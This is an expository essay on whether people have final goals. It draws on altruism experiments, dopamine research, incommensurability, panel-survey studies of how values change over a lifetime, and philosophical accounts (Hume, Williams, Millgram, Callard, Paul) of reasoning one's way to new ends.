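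The experiments don't prove that people are ever altruistic, and the failed replication weakens part of the evidence. Still, some women took Elaine's shocks when they could have left, and the simplest explanation is that some of them wanted her not to suffer. Even a few such people would make egoism false. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, argue that people have several kinds of motive rather than a single goal. The women who left as soon as they could are evidence that self-interest is one of those motives.

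### What evolution and learning built in

Biology has not settled the matter, though some people think it has. The biologist Michael Ghiselin wrote in 1974, "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed." But biologists use "altruism" for behaviour that lowers an animal's own fitness, roughly the number of its descendants, and raises another's. A mother who feeds her baby is not altruistic in that sense, because she is helping her own descendants. She may still want the baby to live for the baby's sake. Natural selection can favour this desire because it helps spread her genes, even if she has no interest in spreading them.

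The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides describe living things as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximisers. Human ancestors who enjoyed sex and grew attached to their babies left more descendants, who inherited these tendencies. For most of human history, wanting sex and wanting to reproduce would have led to much the same behaviour.

A couple who use contraception get sex and closeness while knowingly preventing the reproduction that made selection favour those wants. If their real goal were fitness, and sex only a means to it, contraception would be as pointless to them as penicillin would be to the brother once he knew it would kill his sister. Few men spend much of their time trying to donate to sperm banks, as a man whose top-level goal was fitness would.

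A more plausible built-in objective is the reward that trains the brain during a person's life. In the 1990s, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded from brain cells in monkeys that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. The cells fired when a monkey got an unexpected drop of juice. After a light had preceded the juice many times, they fired at the light instead, and if no juice followed, their activity fell below its usual level. This closely matches a quantity in computer models of learning called the prediction error, which in its simplest form is the reward received, r, minus the reward expected, V:

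error = r − V

new V = old V + a × error

Here a is the speed of learning. If a is 0.5, the juice is worth 1 and the monkey expects nothing at first, then the first error is 1 and the expectation rises to 0.5. The second error is 0.5 and the expectation rises to 0.75. The errors shrink as the monkey comes to expect the juice.

These findings show that one kind of signal helps to train many kinds of behaviour. Brain scans also suggest that activity in a region behind the forehead rises with how much people value different things, such as snacks and money. But an animal need not want the signal that trains its wants, just as natural selection produced a taste for sex without producing a wish for descendants. The thirsty monkey wants juice. It would be odd to say that it wants prediction errors, because then it should prefer not to learn when the juice is coming.

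The dopamine signal also doesn't simply measure pleasure. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine still licked their lips at a sweet taste, a sign that they liked it, but wouldn't cross the cage to eat and starved unless someone fed them. So an animal can enjoy food without pursuing it. This counts against the hedonist view that pleasure drives all pursuit, but it doesn't refute the view that people pursue the pleasure they expect.

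Hedonists can point to a 1954 experiment in which rats repeatedly pressed a lever for electrical stimulation of their brains. But the rats can't have wanted the stimulation before they had felt it, so the current may have created the desire, as a drug can create a craving in someone who had no interest in it.

Reward may explain where a want came from without being what the person wants. Suppose that a boy's parents praise him for sharing his toys, and after some years he wants other children to be happy even when nobody will know what he did. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz, whose work the article on altruism discusses, say that this want has an "egoistic" source, since he has it because it benefited him, but they still count it as a kind of altruism. Whether he has a selfish top-level goal depends on what he wants now. If he would stop sharing once he was sure that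 no more praise was coming, sharing is still a means to praise; otherwise, he has acquired another final goal.

### Does choosing require a common measure?

Another argument for a top-level goal doesn't depend on egoism. The man who praised the bad novel had to weigh honesty against kindness, and to do that, the argument goes, he needed a single scale for both. Whatever that scale measures must be what he really wants, so honesty and kindness are only means to it.

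But a grocer can weigh an apple against a stone, and neither of them exists for the sake of weight. Suppose that the man gives each act a score for honesty, h, and a score for kindness, k, and ranks acts by this formula:

U = 2h + 3k

Telling the truth is honest but unkind, so it scores 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 2. Praising the book is kind but dishonest, so it scores 2 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3, and he praises it. U puts honesty and kindness on a common scale, but he still wants them as two separate things. U only measures how much of one he would give up for the other.

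Some choices don't involve comparing options on a scale. An animal might play when it is fed and safe, look for food when its blood sugar falls, run when it sees a predator, and freeze if it is both hungry and in danger. Its circumstances determine which want controls its behaviour, and it never compares the value of food with the value of safety. Similarly, a parliament can settle a conflict between two parties by its voting rules, without anyone measuring both programmes against a common standard.

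A defender of the argument could say that such an agent isn't fully rational, because someone might exploit it with a series of trades (the money-pump argument). Perhaps a rational agent does need consistent trade-offs, but a formula like the man's would provide them without adding a third goal.

The philosopher Joseph Raz goes further and denies that people always have even a formula. Suppose a woman could become a lawyer or a clarinettist and, after long thought, prefers neither career to the other. It might seem that the two are exactly equal for her. But then a small improvement to one of them should decide the matter:

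If U(law) = U(clarinet), and U(law + $500) > U(law), then U(law + $500) > U(clarinet).

She would rather have the law career with an extra $500 a year than without it. Yet she may find that the $500 doesn't make law better than music. If so, the careers were not equal, and no assignment of numbers fits her preferences. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz calls such options incommensurable. He thinks her reasons make both careers sensible choices but don't settle which to take, and that she can then simply choose.

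Ruth Chang, another philosopher, agrees that one career need not be better than the other or equal to it, but she thinks they can still be compared. She says they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In one of her examples, it is hard to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, but Mozart was clearly more creative than a hopeless painter she calls Talentlessi. Chang imagines a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. She argues that one small improvement can't turn a painter who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't. So Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, though there is no unit of creativity for measuring the gap between them.

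Chang accepts part of the common-measure argument. She thinks every comparison must be made in some respect, such as creativity or how good something is as a career. But the respect can differ between choices, and it need not be a separate result that the options help bring about. Playing the clarinet well is part of what would make music a good career for the woman, just as putting is part of golf.

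A sceptic can explain the woman's hesitation differently. Perhaps she has an exact ranking of the careers but doesn't know it. Or "better career" may be vague, as the philosopher John Broome has suggested for cases like hers. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, and there may likewise be no exact salary at which law becomes better than music. Her hesitation doesn't rule out either explanation, but neither gives any reason to accept the common-measure argument's claim that she couldn't choose without a third value to measure the careers by. Even if she has an exact ranking that she doesn't know, it may be based on two things she wants for their own sake.

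### One goal, several or none

The best candidate for a single top-level goal is probably an inclusive one, which is to make one's life go well as a whole. People do try to do this, which helps explain why someone gives up a promotion to see more of her children and later wonders whether she got the balance right. But the view that this is their single top-level goal avoids counterexamples mainly by counting whatever people want as part of their lives going well, including things that happen after they die. More specific versions, such as that people want only pleasure or only descendants, fit the evidence badly.

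If people have several final goals, we can explain why some women helped Elaine and others left, and why the man might regret a lie he thinks he was right to tell. If honesty and kindness were both just means to a single goal, lying would have served that goal better, and he should feel no worse than someone who takes a $20 note instead of a $10 note. Believers in a single goal can fairly reply that a person who wants only pleasure can still be sorry to miss the opera when she goes to a good dinner. The man's regret therefore doesn't settle the question, but it is easier to understand if he lost something that kindness can't replace.

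A more sceptical view is that people have no final goals, only habits and wants that support one another, as Goetz suggested with his network of values. JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek also say it isn't known whether human beings have terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones. The best evidence for the sceptical view is that people's motives are commonly muddled. Ben may go to hockey games because he wants his team to win, because his brother goes, and because he has always gone. If his brother moved away, Ben might care less about the score, even though he had never thought of the team as a way of seeing his brother. Aristotle's regress argument can't rule out this view, because it doesn't cover wants that support one another in a circle.

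But it is hard to believe that all wants are like this. A man with toothache wants the pain to stop. He may have further reasons, such as needing to sleep before work, but he would want it to stop just as much without them. Hardly anyone would say he was confused about whether this was an end or a means. But it isn't his top-level goal, because he also wants his daughter to pass her exams, and he would still want that if the dentist cured him.

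## How much do people's values change over a lifetime?

The things a person wants for their own sake may be different at thirty and at sixty. To find out how often this happens, researchers run panel surveys, in which they ask the same people the same question every year or two. Each round of interviews is called a wave. Someone who gives a new answer in the second wave may have changed their mind for good, or they may have misheard the question or been in a bad mood that day. People are unreliable about their own reasons, so researchers should expect plenty of this kind of noise.

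Suppose a woman rates the importance of tradition at 4 out of 10 in 2006 and at 8 in 2008. She may have come to value tradition more, or her usual view may be about 6 and she answered a little low the first time and a little high the second. Two interviews aren't enough to tell which, but a third can help, because her next answer should be near 8 if she has changed and near 6 if she hasn't.

### What a third interview adds

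The sociologists Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, built a test on this idea. They compare two models of how a person arrives at an answer y in wave t:

Active updating: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

Settled dispositions: yₜ = U + vₜ

Here v stands for whatever has influenced the person lately, such as a conversation or a news story. In the updating model, the person starts from her last answer and adds the new influence, so its effect lasts until something else moves her. In the settled model, she always starts from a personal baseline, U, which she formed before the study began, and recent influences move her away from it temporarily.

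If people have settled dispositions, their first and second answers are equally good guides to the third. If they update, the second answer is the better guide, and the first adds nothing to it. Kiley and Vaisey put both possibilities into one equation for the expected third answer:

E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

The number φ is the share of the prediction that comes from the second answer. It is 0.5 if everyone has a settled disposition, and it rises towards 1 as lasting change becomes more important. The number β measures consistency, meaning how well the earlier answers predict the third. It would be 0 if people answered at random. The number α is a constant.

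For the woman who answered 4 and then 8, setting β at 1 and α at 0 gives these predictions:

Settled (φ = 0.5): 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6

Updating (φ = 1): 1 × 8 + 0 × 4 = 8

In between (φ = 0.62): 0.62 × 8 + 0.38 × 4 = 6.48

Kiley and Vaisey applied the equation to 183 items from the General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. Between 2006 and 2014 the survey included three panels, each interviewed three times over four years. The researchers found no evidence of updating for 75 of the items, about 40%. For most items φ was between 0.5 and 0.6.

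One item, with a φ of 0.62, was about whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered in all three waves, 257 switched between yes and no from the first wave to the second. If none of them had really changed their view, about half, or 129, should have repeated the new answer in the third wave, because the answer that didn't match their view was equally likely to have come in the first wave or the second. The actual number was 147. Kiley and Vaisey conclude from the difference that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed evidence of lasting change.

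That seems to be an undercount. If p people had changed for good, all of them would keep the new answer, and so would half of the others by chance:

p + (257 − p) / 2 = 147, so p = 37

That is 1.6% of the sample, still very few. Kiley and Vaisey estimate that less than 1% of the sample changed lastingly on most items, and never more than 5% on any item. Lasting change would still be uncommon if those figures were doubled.

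### Where people did change

The item with the highest φ was confidence in the people running the executive branch of the federal government. Its φ was 0.95 in the 2008 to 2012 panel but only 0.57 in the 2010 to 2014 panel. Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the first two waves of the earlier panel, so people were judging a different president. A Democrat who lost confidence in the White House under Bush and regained it under Obama may have wanted the same things throughout, so a lasting change in an answer is not always a change in a value.

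Changes also lasted longer when something outside the person helped to sustain them. For example, someone who starts going to church makes friends there who expect to see her next Sunday. Party membership, drinking in bars and owning a gun showed the same pattern. By contrast, evidence of lasting change in whether people called themselves liberal or conservative disappeared after age 30.

All six items about gay rights showed updating. Many political leaders changed their position on gay marriage in those years, and the subject was constantly in the news. Support for legalizing marijuana was also rising, but Kiley and Vaisey found little updating on that question and attributed most of the rise to younger people replacing older ones. A country's values can therefore change a great deal while most of its citizens keep theirs. In 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against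 interracial marriage, and three decades later so few did that the survey dropped the question.

Age made a consistent difference on only 22 of the 108 items that showed some updating. On most of these 22, people aged 30 or under changed more, as one would expect if values harden in early adulthood. But older people changed more on eight items, including whether aging parents should live with their children. Many people probably don't think hard about that until their own parents are old.

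The test can miss real change. If everyone in the country moved two points in the same direction, the shift would appear in α and φ would stay the same. Careless answers can also hide change, because they pull φ towards 0.5. And some of the 75 items showed "no evidence of updating" because the answers were too erratic to predict, not because people had a firm view. Answers about racial stereotypes, for example, had almost no consistency from one wave to the next.

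In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) tried a second method, which compares the answers from all waves instead of only predicting the last. Answers four years apart should resemble each other as much as answers two years apart if people have settled dispositions, but less if they update. For instance, if people update and the correlation between neighbouring waves is 0.8, the correlation between the first and third should be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

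Vaisey and Kiley ran this analysis separately for each panel, which gave 536 data sets from the same 183 items. The settled model fitted better in 71% of them and the updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. The updating model fitted better in all three panels for only three items: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. Gun ownership is a useful check on the method, because a gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it. The second study shows that the result doesn't depend on one statistical technique, but it isn't independent confirmation, because it used the same people and questions as the first.

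Vaisey and Kiley point out that U also includes any lasting quirk in how a person answers surveys, so a settled baseline isn't necessarily a deep value. For example, someone who never ticks "strongly agree" will look settled on every subject.

### Short panels and long ones

Other sociologists doubted that four years was long enough. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used six long-running panels from five countries and 428 measures of attitudes, values and the like. He found strong evidence that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout life. These changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, and answers also fluctuated substantially from year to year.

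The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. A man's view of tradition might rise by 0.1 points a year on a ten-point scale, while his mood on the day typically moves his answer by a whole point in either direction. The noise would easily hide the 0.4-point rise over four years, but the 3-point rise over thirty years would be hard to miss. Without either making an arithmetic error, a researcher with the four-year panel would call him settled, and one with the thirty-year panel would say that he had changed.

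Rare changes also add up. Suppose that 1.6% of people make a lasting change on some question every two years, as in the abortion example, and that the rate stays the same throughout adult life. Over forty years there are twenty such intervals, so the share who make at least one lasting change is:

1 − 0.984²⁰ ≈ 0.28

More than a quarter of people would eventually change their view on a question that looks almost perfectly stable in any one panel. The rate of change probably falls with age for many questions, which would lower this figure. But someone with a hundred such opinions would still make a lasting change to one or two of them every couple of years.

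In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (2023), Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues argue that the dispute arose because researchers had asked whether people change, not how much. They measured what share of the variation in panel survey answers, excluding noise, comes from individuals changing over time. In a simplified version, if lasting differences between people contribute 9 units of variance and change within people contributes 1, the share is 1 / (9 + 1), or 10%. Across 609 items from seven surveys in five countries, they found that change was common but generally small. In the United States, change was less common among college graduates than among people without a degree.

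Sociologists can use this measure to study why people differ from one another. To predict whether Katya will still care about the sick at seventy, we need to know how much her own values are likely to change. Such change may explain little of the difference between her and a man who has never cared about the sick, yet still matter a great deal to her patients.

The causes of the changes that do occur are also unclear. Marriage and parenthood are obvious candidates, but people who marry may have been changing already. *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) compared people who went through an event with similar people who had not yet done so, and measured how much more the first group's views changed. The events were marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement. The data came from four panel surveys in Germany, Switzerland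 and Britain, with 40 measures of political views, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

The median effect was 0.01 of the scale. Starting work was a partial exception, since it moved some views on immigration by 0.08 to 0.10 and made people less trusting. Individuals still changed over the years. The median person's trend covered 0.14 of the scale, and about a third of the trends covered more than 0.25, though noise must account for some of that change.

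An average effect near zero can also hide changes in opposite directions. If a first child made half of all parents more conservative and the other half less so, the average would barely move. Buchinger's doctoral dissertation on the importance people attach to life goals suggests that something like this can happen. Men already gave more importance than women to career success and less to family goals, and parenthood widened the gap. Life goals are closer to final goals than opinions about immigration are, so Keskintürk's results may not apply to them.

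### Three things that can stay the same

Surveys of Schwartz's ten basic values would seem a better source than a collection of political opinions, because he chose the values to cover what people care about in general. But researchers use "stability" for at least three different facts about them. Imagine that Ben, Janet and Katya rate two of the values, tradition and stimulation (Schwartz's word for excitement and novelty), at 25 and again at 55:

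| | Tradition at 25 | Tradition at 55 | Stimulation at 25 | Stimulation at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 3 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Janet | 4 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Katya | 5 | 9 | 8 | 8 |

Katya scores highest on both values at both ages, and Ben lowest. Psychologists call this rank-order stability, and here it is perfect. But the average score for tradition rose from 4 to 8, and all three people used to put stimulation above tradition and now do the opposite. A researcher who reported only the rank order would miss both changes.

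The order in which a person ranks their values matters most for predicting what they will do, but its stability is easy to overestimate. Schwartz and Anat Bardi reported in 2001 that people in most countries rank benevolence at or near the top and power at or near the bottom. Two strangers' rankings are therefore rather alike, so a person's ranking at 50 would somewhat resemble their ranking at 20 even if a stranger's had replaced it.

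Michele Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) followed young Italians for eight years and found that those who gave a value more weight than their peers did mostly continued to do so, but the average importance of some values shifted. Surveys of people of different ages show that older people tend to give more weight to tradition, conformity and security and less to pleasure and excitement. Setionago (2026), in *How your personal values change as you age*, reports on newer research in which people's values shifted predictably with age, and narrowly defined values revealed more about their stage of life than broad ones did. A difference between today's twenty-year-olds and seventy-year-olds does not by itself show that anyone has changed, though, because the older group may already have valued tradition more when they were young.

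When people's values change, they seem to change in a pattern. Bardi and colleagues found in 2009 that when one value became more important to someone, values with similar aims tended to rise slightly with it and opposing values tended to fall. Random errors in people's answers would not produce this pattern, so it is good evidence that at least some of the changes were real.

In 2014 Bardi and colleagues asked whether people's values adapt to a new life or lead them to choose it. They studied police recruits, psychology and business students, and Poles who had moved to Britain. In all three groups, people's values already suited the new setting soon after they entered it, which suggests that they had chosen it partly for that reason. Values adapted more clearly among the migrants, whose lives had changed in more ways.

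Even changes after migration may not last. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues followed people of Finnish descent who moved from Russia to Finland. After the move, the migrants gave more importance to universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and to security. By a later wave of the study, these values had moved back towards their earlier levels. The settled model predicts this return, which the study would have missed if it had stopped after the second wave.

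A change in the values of the man who praised his friend's novel would be hard to detect in any of these studies. If he put honesty first in his twenties and kindness first in his fifties, his benevolence score might stay the same, because it covers both.

### Do people expect to change?

In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported that people underestimate how much they will change, a mistake they called the end of history illusion. Their studies included more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In one study, participants rated how important each of Schwartz's ten values was to them at the time. Some then rated the values as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later.

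At every age, people remembered more change in their values over the past decade than they expected over the next. Thirty-year-olds, for example, predicted less change than forty-year-olds remembered. The same pattern held for personality and tastes. In another study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier.

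An obvious weakness is that the researchers compared predictions with memories. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, perhaps because they like to think they have grown, their predictions could be right and their memories wrong. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this against an American panel whose members had described their personalities twice, about ten years apart. The measured changes were closer to what people remembered than to what they predicted. But this check covered personality, not values. It also used only two waves, so noise in either one counts as change, a problem Kiley and Vaisey designed their method to avoid.

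A further objection concerns what a sensible prediction looks like. Suppose that a woman's rating of tradition is equally likely to rise or fall by 2 points over the next decade:

Expected change: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0

Expected size of the change: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2

If someone knows that her rating will almost certainly change over the next ten years, but not in which direction, her best single guess is her present rating. If she later reports a change of 2 points, researchers who compare it with her guess will find a gap of 2 points, even though she made no mistake. Part of the gap in the original studies could have arisen this way. The concert prices are less open to this objection, because someone who expects her tastes to change should offer less for a ticket to see a current favourite in ten years, even if she doesn't know how they will change. However, the prices are evidence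 about taste in music, and people may have had other reasons to pay little for an old favourite, such as having already seen it.

The illusion is probably real for some tastes, but its size for values is uncertain. Either way, a person's confidence that she will always put her family first is weak evidence that she will, because people who did change their priorities may have been just as confident beforehand.

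### Dropping a goal and changing a value

People abandon goals far more often than they seem to change their values in the panel studies. When someone gives up on a marathon, a degree or a business, friends may conclude that she no longer cares about what she was pursuing. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes of goal adjustment* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) combined 1,421 results from 235 studies of how people respond when a goal becomes too difficult. It distinguishes letting a goal go (disengagement) from taking up a new or modified one (re-engagement), and both from a person's general readiness to adjust (flexibility).

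Re-engagement can take three forms. Suppose the novelist finally accepts that her book is bad. She may write short stories instead, as another means to her higher goal of being a good writer. She may settle for a smaller version of her original goal, such as one good chapter to show her friends. Or she may take up a different higher goal and train as a nurse. Only the last looks like a change in what she wants for its own sake, and even then she may have wanted to look after people all along but never had the time.

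People who faced setbacks were somewhat more likely to disengage from their goals (a correlation of 0.14). Those who disengaged more readily reported slightly less distress (−0.12), but there was no clear link with well-being. People who found new goals reported greater well-being (0.26), and so did flexible people (0.33). Most of the studies measured everything at one time, so it may be that contented people find it easier to move on. The review rates the evidence as low to moderate, partly because of this study design and partly because journals may have favoured positive results.

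These findings don't show how often dropping a goal reflects a change in values. Most of the studies used questionnaires about how easily people let goals go, and a person can do that often while her deeper aims stay the same. Some theorists of goal adjustment think people also revise their values when circumstances block their goals, especially in old age. According to earlier research that the review describes, people find it harder to give up goals that fit their own interests and sense of themselves than goals that others have pressed on them. One would expect this if the more personal goals served something they still wanted.

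Seeing what people do when the obstacle disappears would help show whether they gave up a goal or only stopped pursuing it. The novelist might stop writing but still envy every friend who publishes. According to the review, people who stop trying but remain attached to the goal tend to be worse off for it. If a publisher offered her a contract and a patient editor, and she went back to her desk that evening, she had still wanted to write after she stopped. If she turned the offer down without regret, and not out of fear of failing again, she had probably stopped wanting to write.

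## Can reasoning give a person a new final goal?

The novelist who turned down the contract may have stopped wanting to write without thinking about it, as people lose a taste for sweets. Or she may have thought hard and concluded that writing wasn't worth doing. If she had wanted to write only for fame, she could have reached that conclusion by learning that her books would never make her famous. If she had wanted to write for its own sake, it is harder to see what her reasoning could have started from. On a view that goes back to the 18th century, reasoning only finds ways to get what people already want, so it could never by itself give her a new final goal.

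### Starting from what one already wants

The classic statement of this view is *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the Scottish philosopher David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume thinks people can use reasoning only to work out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and to discover what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and the sum alone would not move him to do anything. Learning that one thing causes another makes no difference to someone who is indifferent to both. Hume infers that reason produces no impulse of its own, and so can't counter a desire, since only another impulse could do that. He concludes that reason is and ought only to be "the slave of the passions", by which he means desires and emotions.

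Reasoning can end a desire that depends on a mistake. Hume says he would stop longing for a fruit if someone convinced him that it tastes bad, and would stop wanting to do something as a means to an end once he learned that it wouldn't work. But he thinks a desire that involves no false belief can't be contrary to reason, even if a man would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched.

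Many people would say that they have reasoned their way to a goal. Hume replies that some desires, such as kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. This is a fair warning, because people are often wrong about why they act. But Hume can use the same reply to dismiss every report of reasoning one's way to a final goal, which his theory says is impossible.

Hume is less convincing when he claims that a passion doesn't represent anything. He says his anger no more refers to something else than his height does, but people are angry at someone, about something. In *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* (1993), the philosopher Elijah Millgram points out that it would be very odd to say "I want this, but it is in no way desirable." If wanting something commits a person to its being desirable, then a want, unlike a height, can be mistaken.

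Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, defended a broader version of Hume's view in *Internal and external reasons*. He holds that someone has a reason to do a thing only if they could come to want to do it by deliberating from the motives they already have. He calls these motives the person's "subjective motivational set", or S, which includes loyalties, projects and habits of emotional reaction as well as desires. Like Hume, he discounts desires that rest on false beliefs. For example, a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes the petrol in front of him for gin has no reason to drink it.

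Williams's main example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen comes from a family of soldiers who insist that he has a reason to join the army, but he hates everything about military life. A moving speech from his family might make him want to enlist, but it would not show that he already had a reason to. To show that, they would have to establish that he would want to enlist if he deliberated correctly, and he has no motive from which such deliberation could start. Williams thinks that critics can fairly call some people selfish or cruel for lacking a motive, but that calling them irrational is "bluff".

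Williams still allows a great deal of change. By imagining something in detail, a person can lose a desire or form a new one. The novelist might picture six more years at her desk, hour by hour, and find that she doesn't want them. Deliberation can also include weighing one aim against another or deciding what would make an evening entertaining. Williams says there is no fixed boundary between rational thought and conversion. He therefore accepts that people can reach new final goals by thinking, and denies only that reasoning could lead someone to a goal regardless of what they cared about before.

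It is hard to say what a theory this generous rules out, because if a conversion can count as deliberation, Owen might be able to reach almost anything from his S, including joining the army. Wang (王, 2024), in *外在理由与伦理生活* ("External Reasons and Ethical Life"), distinguishes the two more sharply, arguing against Williams that conversion is a different psychological process from deliberation and that a converted person can recognise facts about what is valuable and act on them. If so, Owen could have a reason to enlist that he could not have reached by deliberating. Williams could fairly ask how anyone would tell such recognition from the effect of a moving speech, since Owen would feel equally sure after either.

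### Making a vague goal specific

Many final goals are too vague to act on. In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, an essay on Aristotle, Wiggins (1980) distinguishes means to an end from parts of it, as Ackrill did when he described putting as part of playing golf. Someone who wants to be warm needs only a means, such as a cloak, but someone who wants to be a good friend also has to work out what being one consists of. Wiggins takes Aristotle to regard this as partly an intellectual problem, which people can solve well or badly.

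Henry Richardson, another American philosopher, proposed in his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, that a person should solve it by choosing the specification that fits best with all their other ends. The man who praised the bad novel wants to be a good friend, and he could take this to mean either helping his friends with what they are trying to do or never hurting them. He also wants to be honest, and he would like his friend's next book to be better. Only helping her fits those ends, so he has a reason to take being a good friend to mean helping. Next time he gently tells her which chapters don't work. He now wants to do this for its own sake, because he sees it as part of being her friend.

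A follower of Hume could say that the man has no new final goal, since he wanted to be a good friend before and still does. But two men could start with that same vague wish and, because their other ends differ, specify it in ways that require opposite things, so the wish alone doesn't determine how a man will specify it. Whether the man's final goal has changed depends on how specifically we describe it, and we need the more specific description to predict what he will do with a manuscript.

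### Wanting something to live for

A person can also want to have goals. *Choosing Ends* (Schmidtz 2008) describes a teenager, Kate, who wants a career but has no idea what to do with her life. She decides to become a surgeon. Schmidtz calls her wish to settle on a career a maieutic end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by acquiring another end. She chose surgery in order to have a career, but she need not pursue it for that reason, and at forty she may care about it for its own sake.

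Schmidtz argues that Kate no longer pursues surgery as a means to having a career, because her teenage goal was to settle on a career, and once she had done so there was nothing left of it to pursue. She still values having a career, but she would need to pursue one again only if she were at risk of losing it. Schmidtz admits that some people go on treating their work as a means, and he regards whether a given person does so as a question about psychology, not logic. A change in circumstances can help to answer it. If Kate became a surgeon only for prestige, she would lose her reason to operate when she stopped caring about prestige. Schmidtz suggests that he may have cultivated a love of writing partly because it would help him get an academic job, but he finds it implausible that he would have to stop wanting to write when he retired.

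He extends the idea to life as a whole. People begin with an unchosen wish to survive, which weakens if they have nothing to survive for, so they have reason to find things to live for. Once they have found them, survival matters as a means to those things, and the original wish is no longer needed.

This explains why Kate needed some goal, but it explains less well why she came to love surgery. She could not just decide to love it. Schmidtz says that people often grow into an end through habit, as they grow into a marriage. Reasoning may have taken Kate to medical school, but years in the operating theatre probably did more to make surgery a final goal.

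### Learning what is worth wanting

Some people find a new goal without looking for one. Millgram describes Michelle, who looked after plants in offices. One tree had lost nearly all its leaves, and she tried to revive it because replacing it would have been expensive. She pruned it, watered it carefully and applied rooting hormone. It recovered, and Michelle was thrilled. She came to want to care for trees, and then, more generally, to bring living things back to health. She decided that her next job should involve that kind of work.

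Millgram thinks Michelle learned what to want much as people learn facts. Someone who opens the refrigerator sees that there is milk inside, without inferring it from other beliefs. He regards pleasure as a similar kind of judgment, that what one is experiencing is desirable. Such judgments can be wrong, as a drug addict's often are, but so can eyesight. Michelle then generalised from her experience with the tree, as someone might from an observation.

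A hedonist would say that Michelle wanted pleasure from the start and only discovered a new source of it. Millgram replies that this mistakes a sign of the goal for the goal. People who look into a question usually end up more convinced of something, but they want the truth, not the feeling of conviction. He also notes that Michelle says she wants to tend trees, not to get pleasure by tending them. Her word is weak evidence, but her reaction could be better evidence if she learned that fumes from the rooting hormone had caused her thrill. If she had been after pleasure, this would be good news, because she could buy more hormone. But if she had taken her pleasure as a sign that trees were worth caring for, she would start to doubt the sign.

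In the interview *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, Millgram argues that people need to learn in this way. A migrating bird can rely on an inborn desire to fly south because winter comes every year. But people take up occupations that didn't exist when natural selection shaped their wants, so they can't have been born knowing what matters in each. Millgram gives his own career as an example. He went into philosophy expecting to establish lasting results, but found that other philosophers soon took such results apart and that he enjoyed taking theirs apart. His account is plausible, but it doesn't show that his final goals changed. People could be born with a few general wants, such as for understanding or for other people's respect, and only learn how to satisfy them in each new occupation.

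### Working towards a value one does not yet hold

In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who deliberately try to acquire a value that they can't yet fully appreciate. A student takes a music class because she wants to love classical music, though it still bores her. She may promise herself chocolate for staying awake through a symphony. Callard says the student has a "proleptic" reason to listen, one based partly on a value she has yet to acquire. This reason combines something she cares about now, such as the chocolate or her grade, with the value of the music, which she grasps only dimly.

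The student cares about more than her grade. She feels that listening for a grade is a poor way to listen, and being able to pass the exam wouldn't be enough to satisfy her. Similarly, Schmidtz observes that people sometimes choose a career because they want the wholehearted attitude that goes with it and don't yet have it.

One could object that the student already wants to love music, so her new love serves an old desire. That desire explains why she enrolled, but it doesn't determine what she will come to value. She can't yet say what is good about a string quartet, and when she can, she will probably think her old reasons for wanting to love music were shallow.

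### Choosing an experience that changes one's values

Callard's student changes gradually and can stop at any time. The American philosopher L. A. Paul writes about experiences that change people suddenly and can't be tried out first. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines someone who has a single chance to become a vampire. Their friends who have become vampires all say it is wonderful. But a human can't know what it is like to be a vampire, and the friends may love drinking blood only because they now have a vampire's tastes. Paul thinks having a first child can be like this.

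Deciding whether to have a first child raises two problems for anyone who wants to choose by expected utility. A woman who has never had a child doesn't know how good she would find it, so she can't give the outcome a number. And if having the child would change what she values, she doesn't know whether to use her present values or her later ones. Paul suggests she can choose based on whether she wants to discover what the new life is like.

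Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes a different solution. The woman should treat her future values as something she is uncertain about, as she might treat the weather, and then take a weighted average of how her present and future selves would value each life. Suppose that she now gives childlessness a 7 and parenthood a 4, and that she would keep those values if she stayed childless. If she had a child, there is an 80% chance that she would come to value parenthood at 9 and a 20% chance that she would still value it at 4:

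Expected later value of parenthood = 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8

If w is the weight she gives to her present self and 1 − w the weight she gives to her later self, the two options come to:

Having a child: 4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w

Staying childless: 7w + 7(1 − w) = 7

Having a child scores higher if the weight she gives her present values, w, is less than 0.25. The calculation assumes that a 9 from her later self means the same as a 9 from her present self. This is a large assumption, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary.

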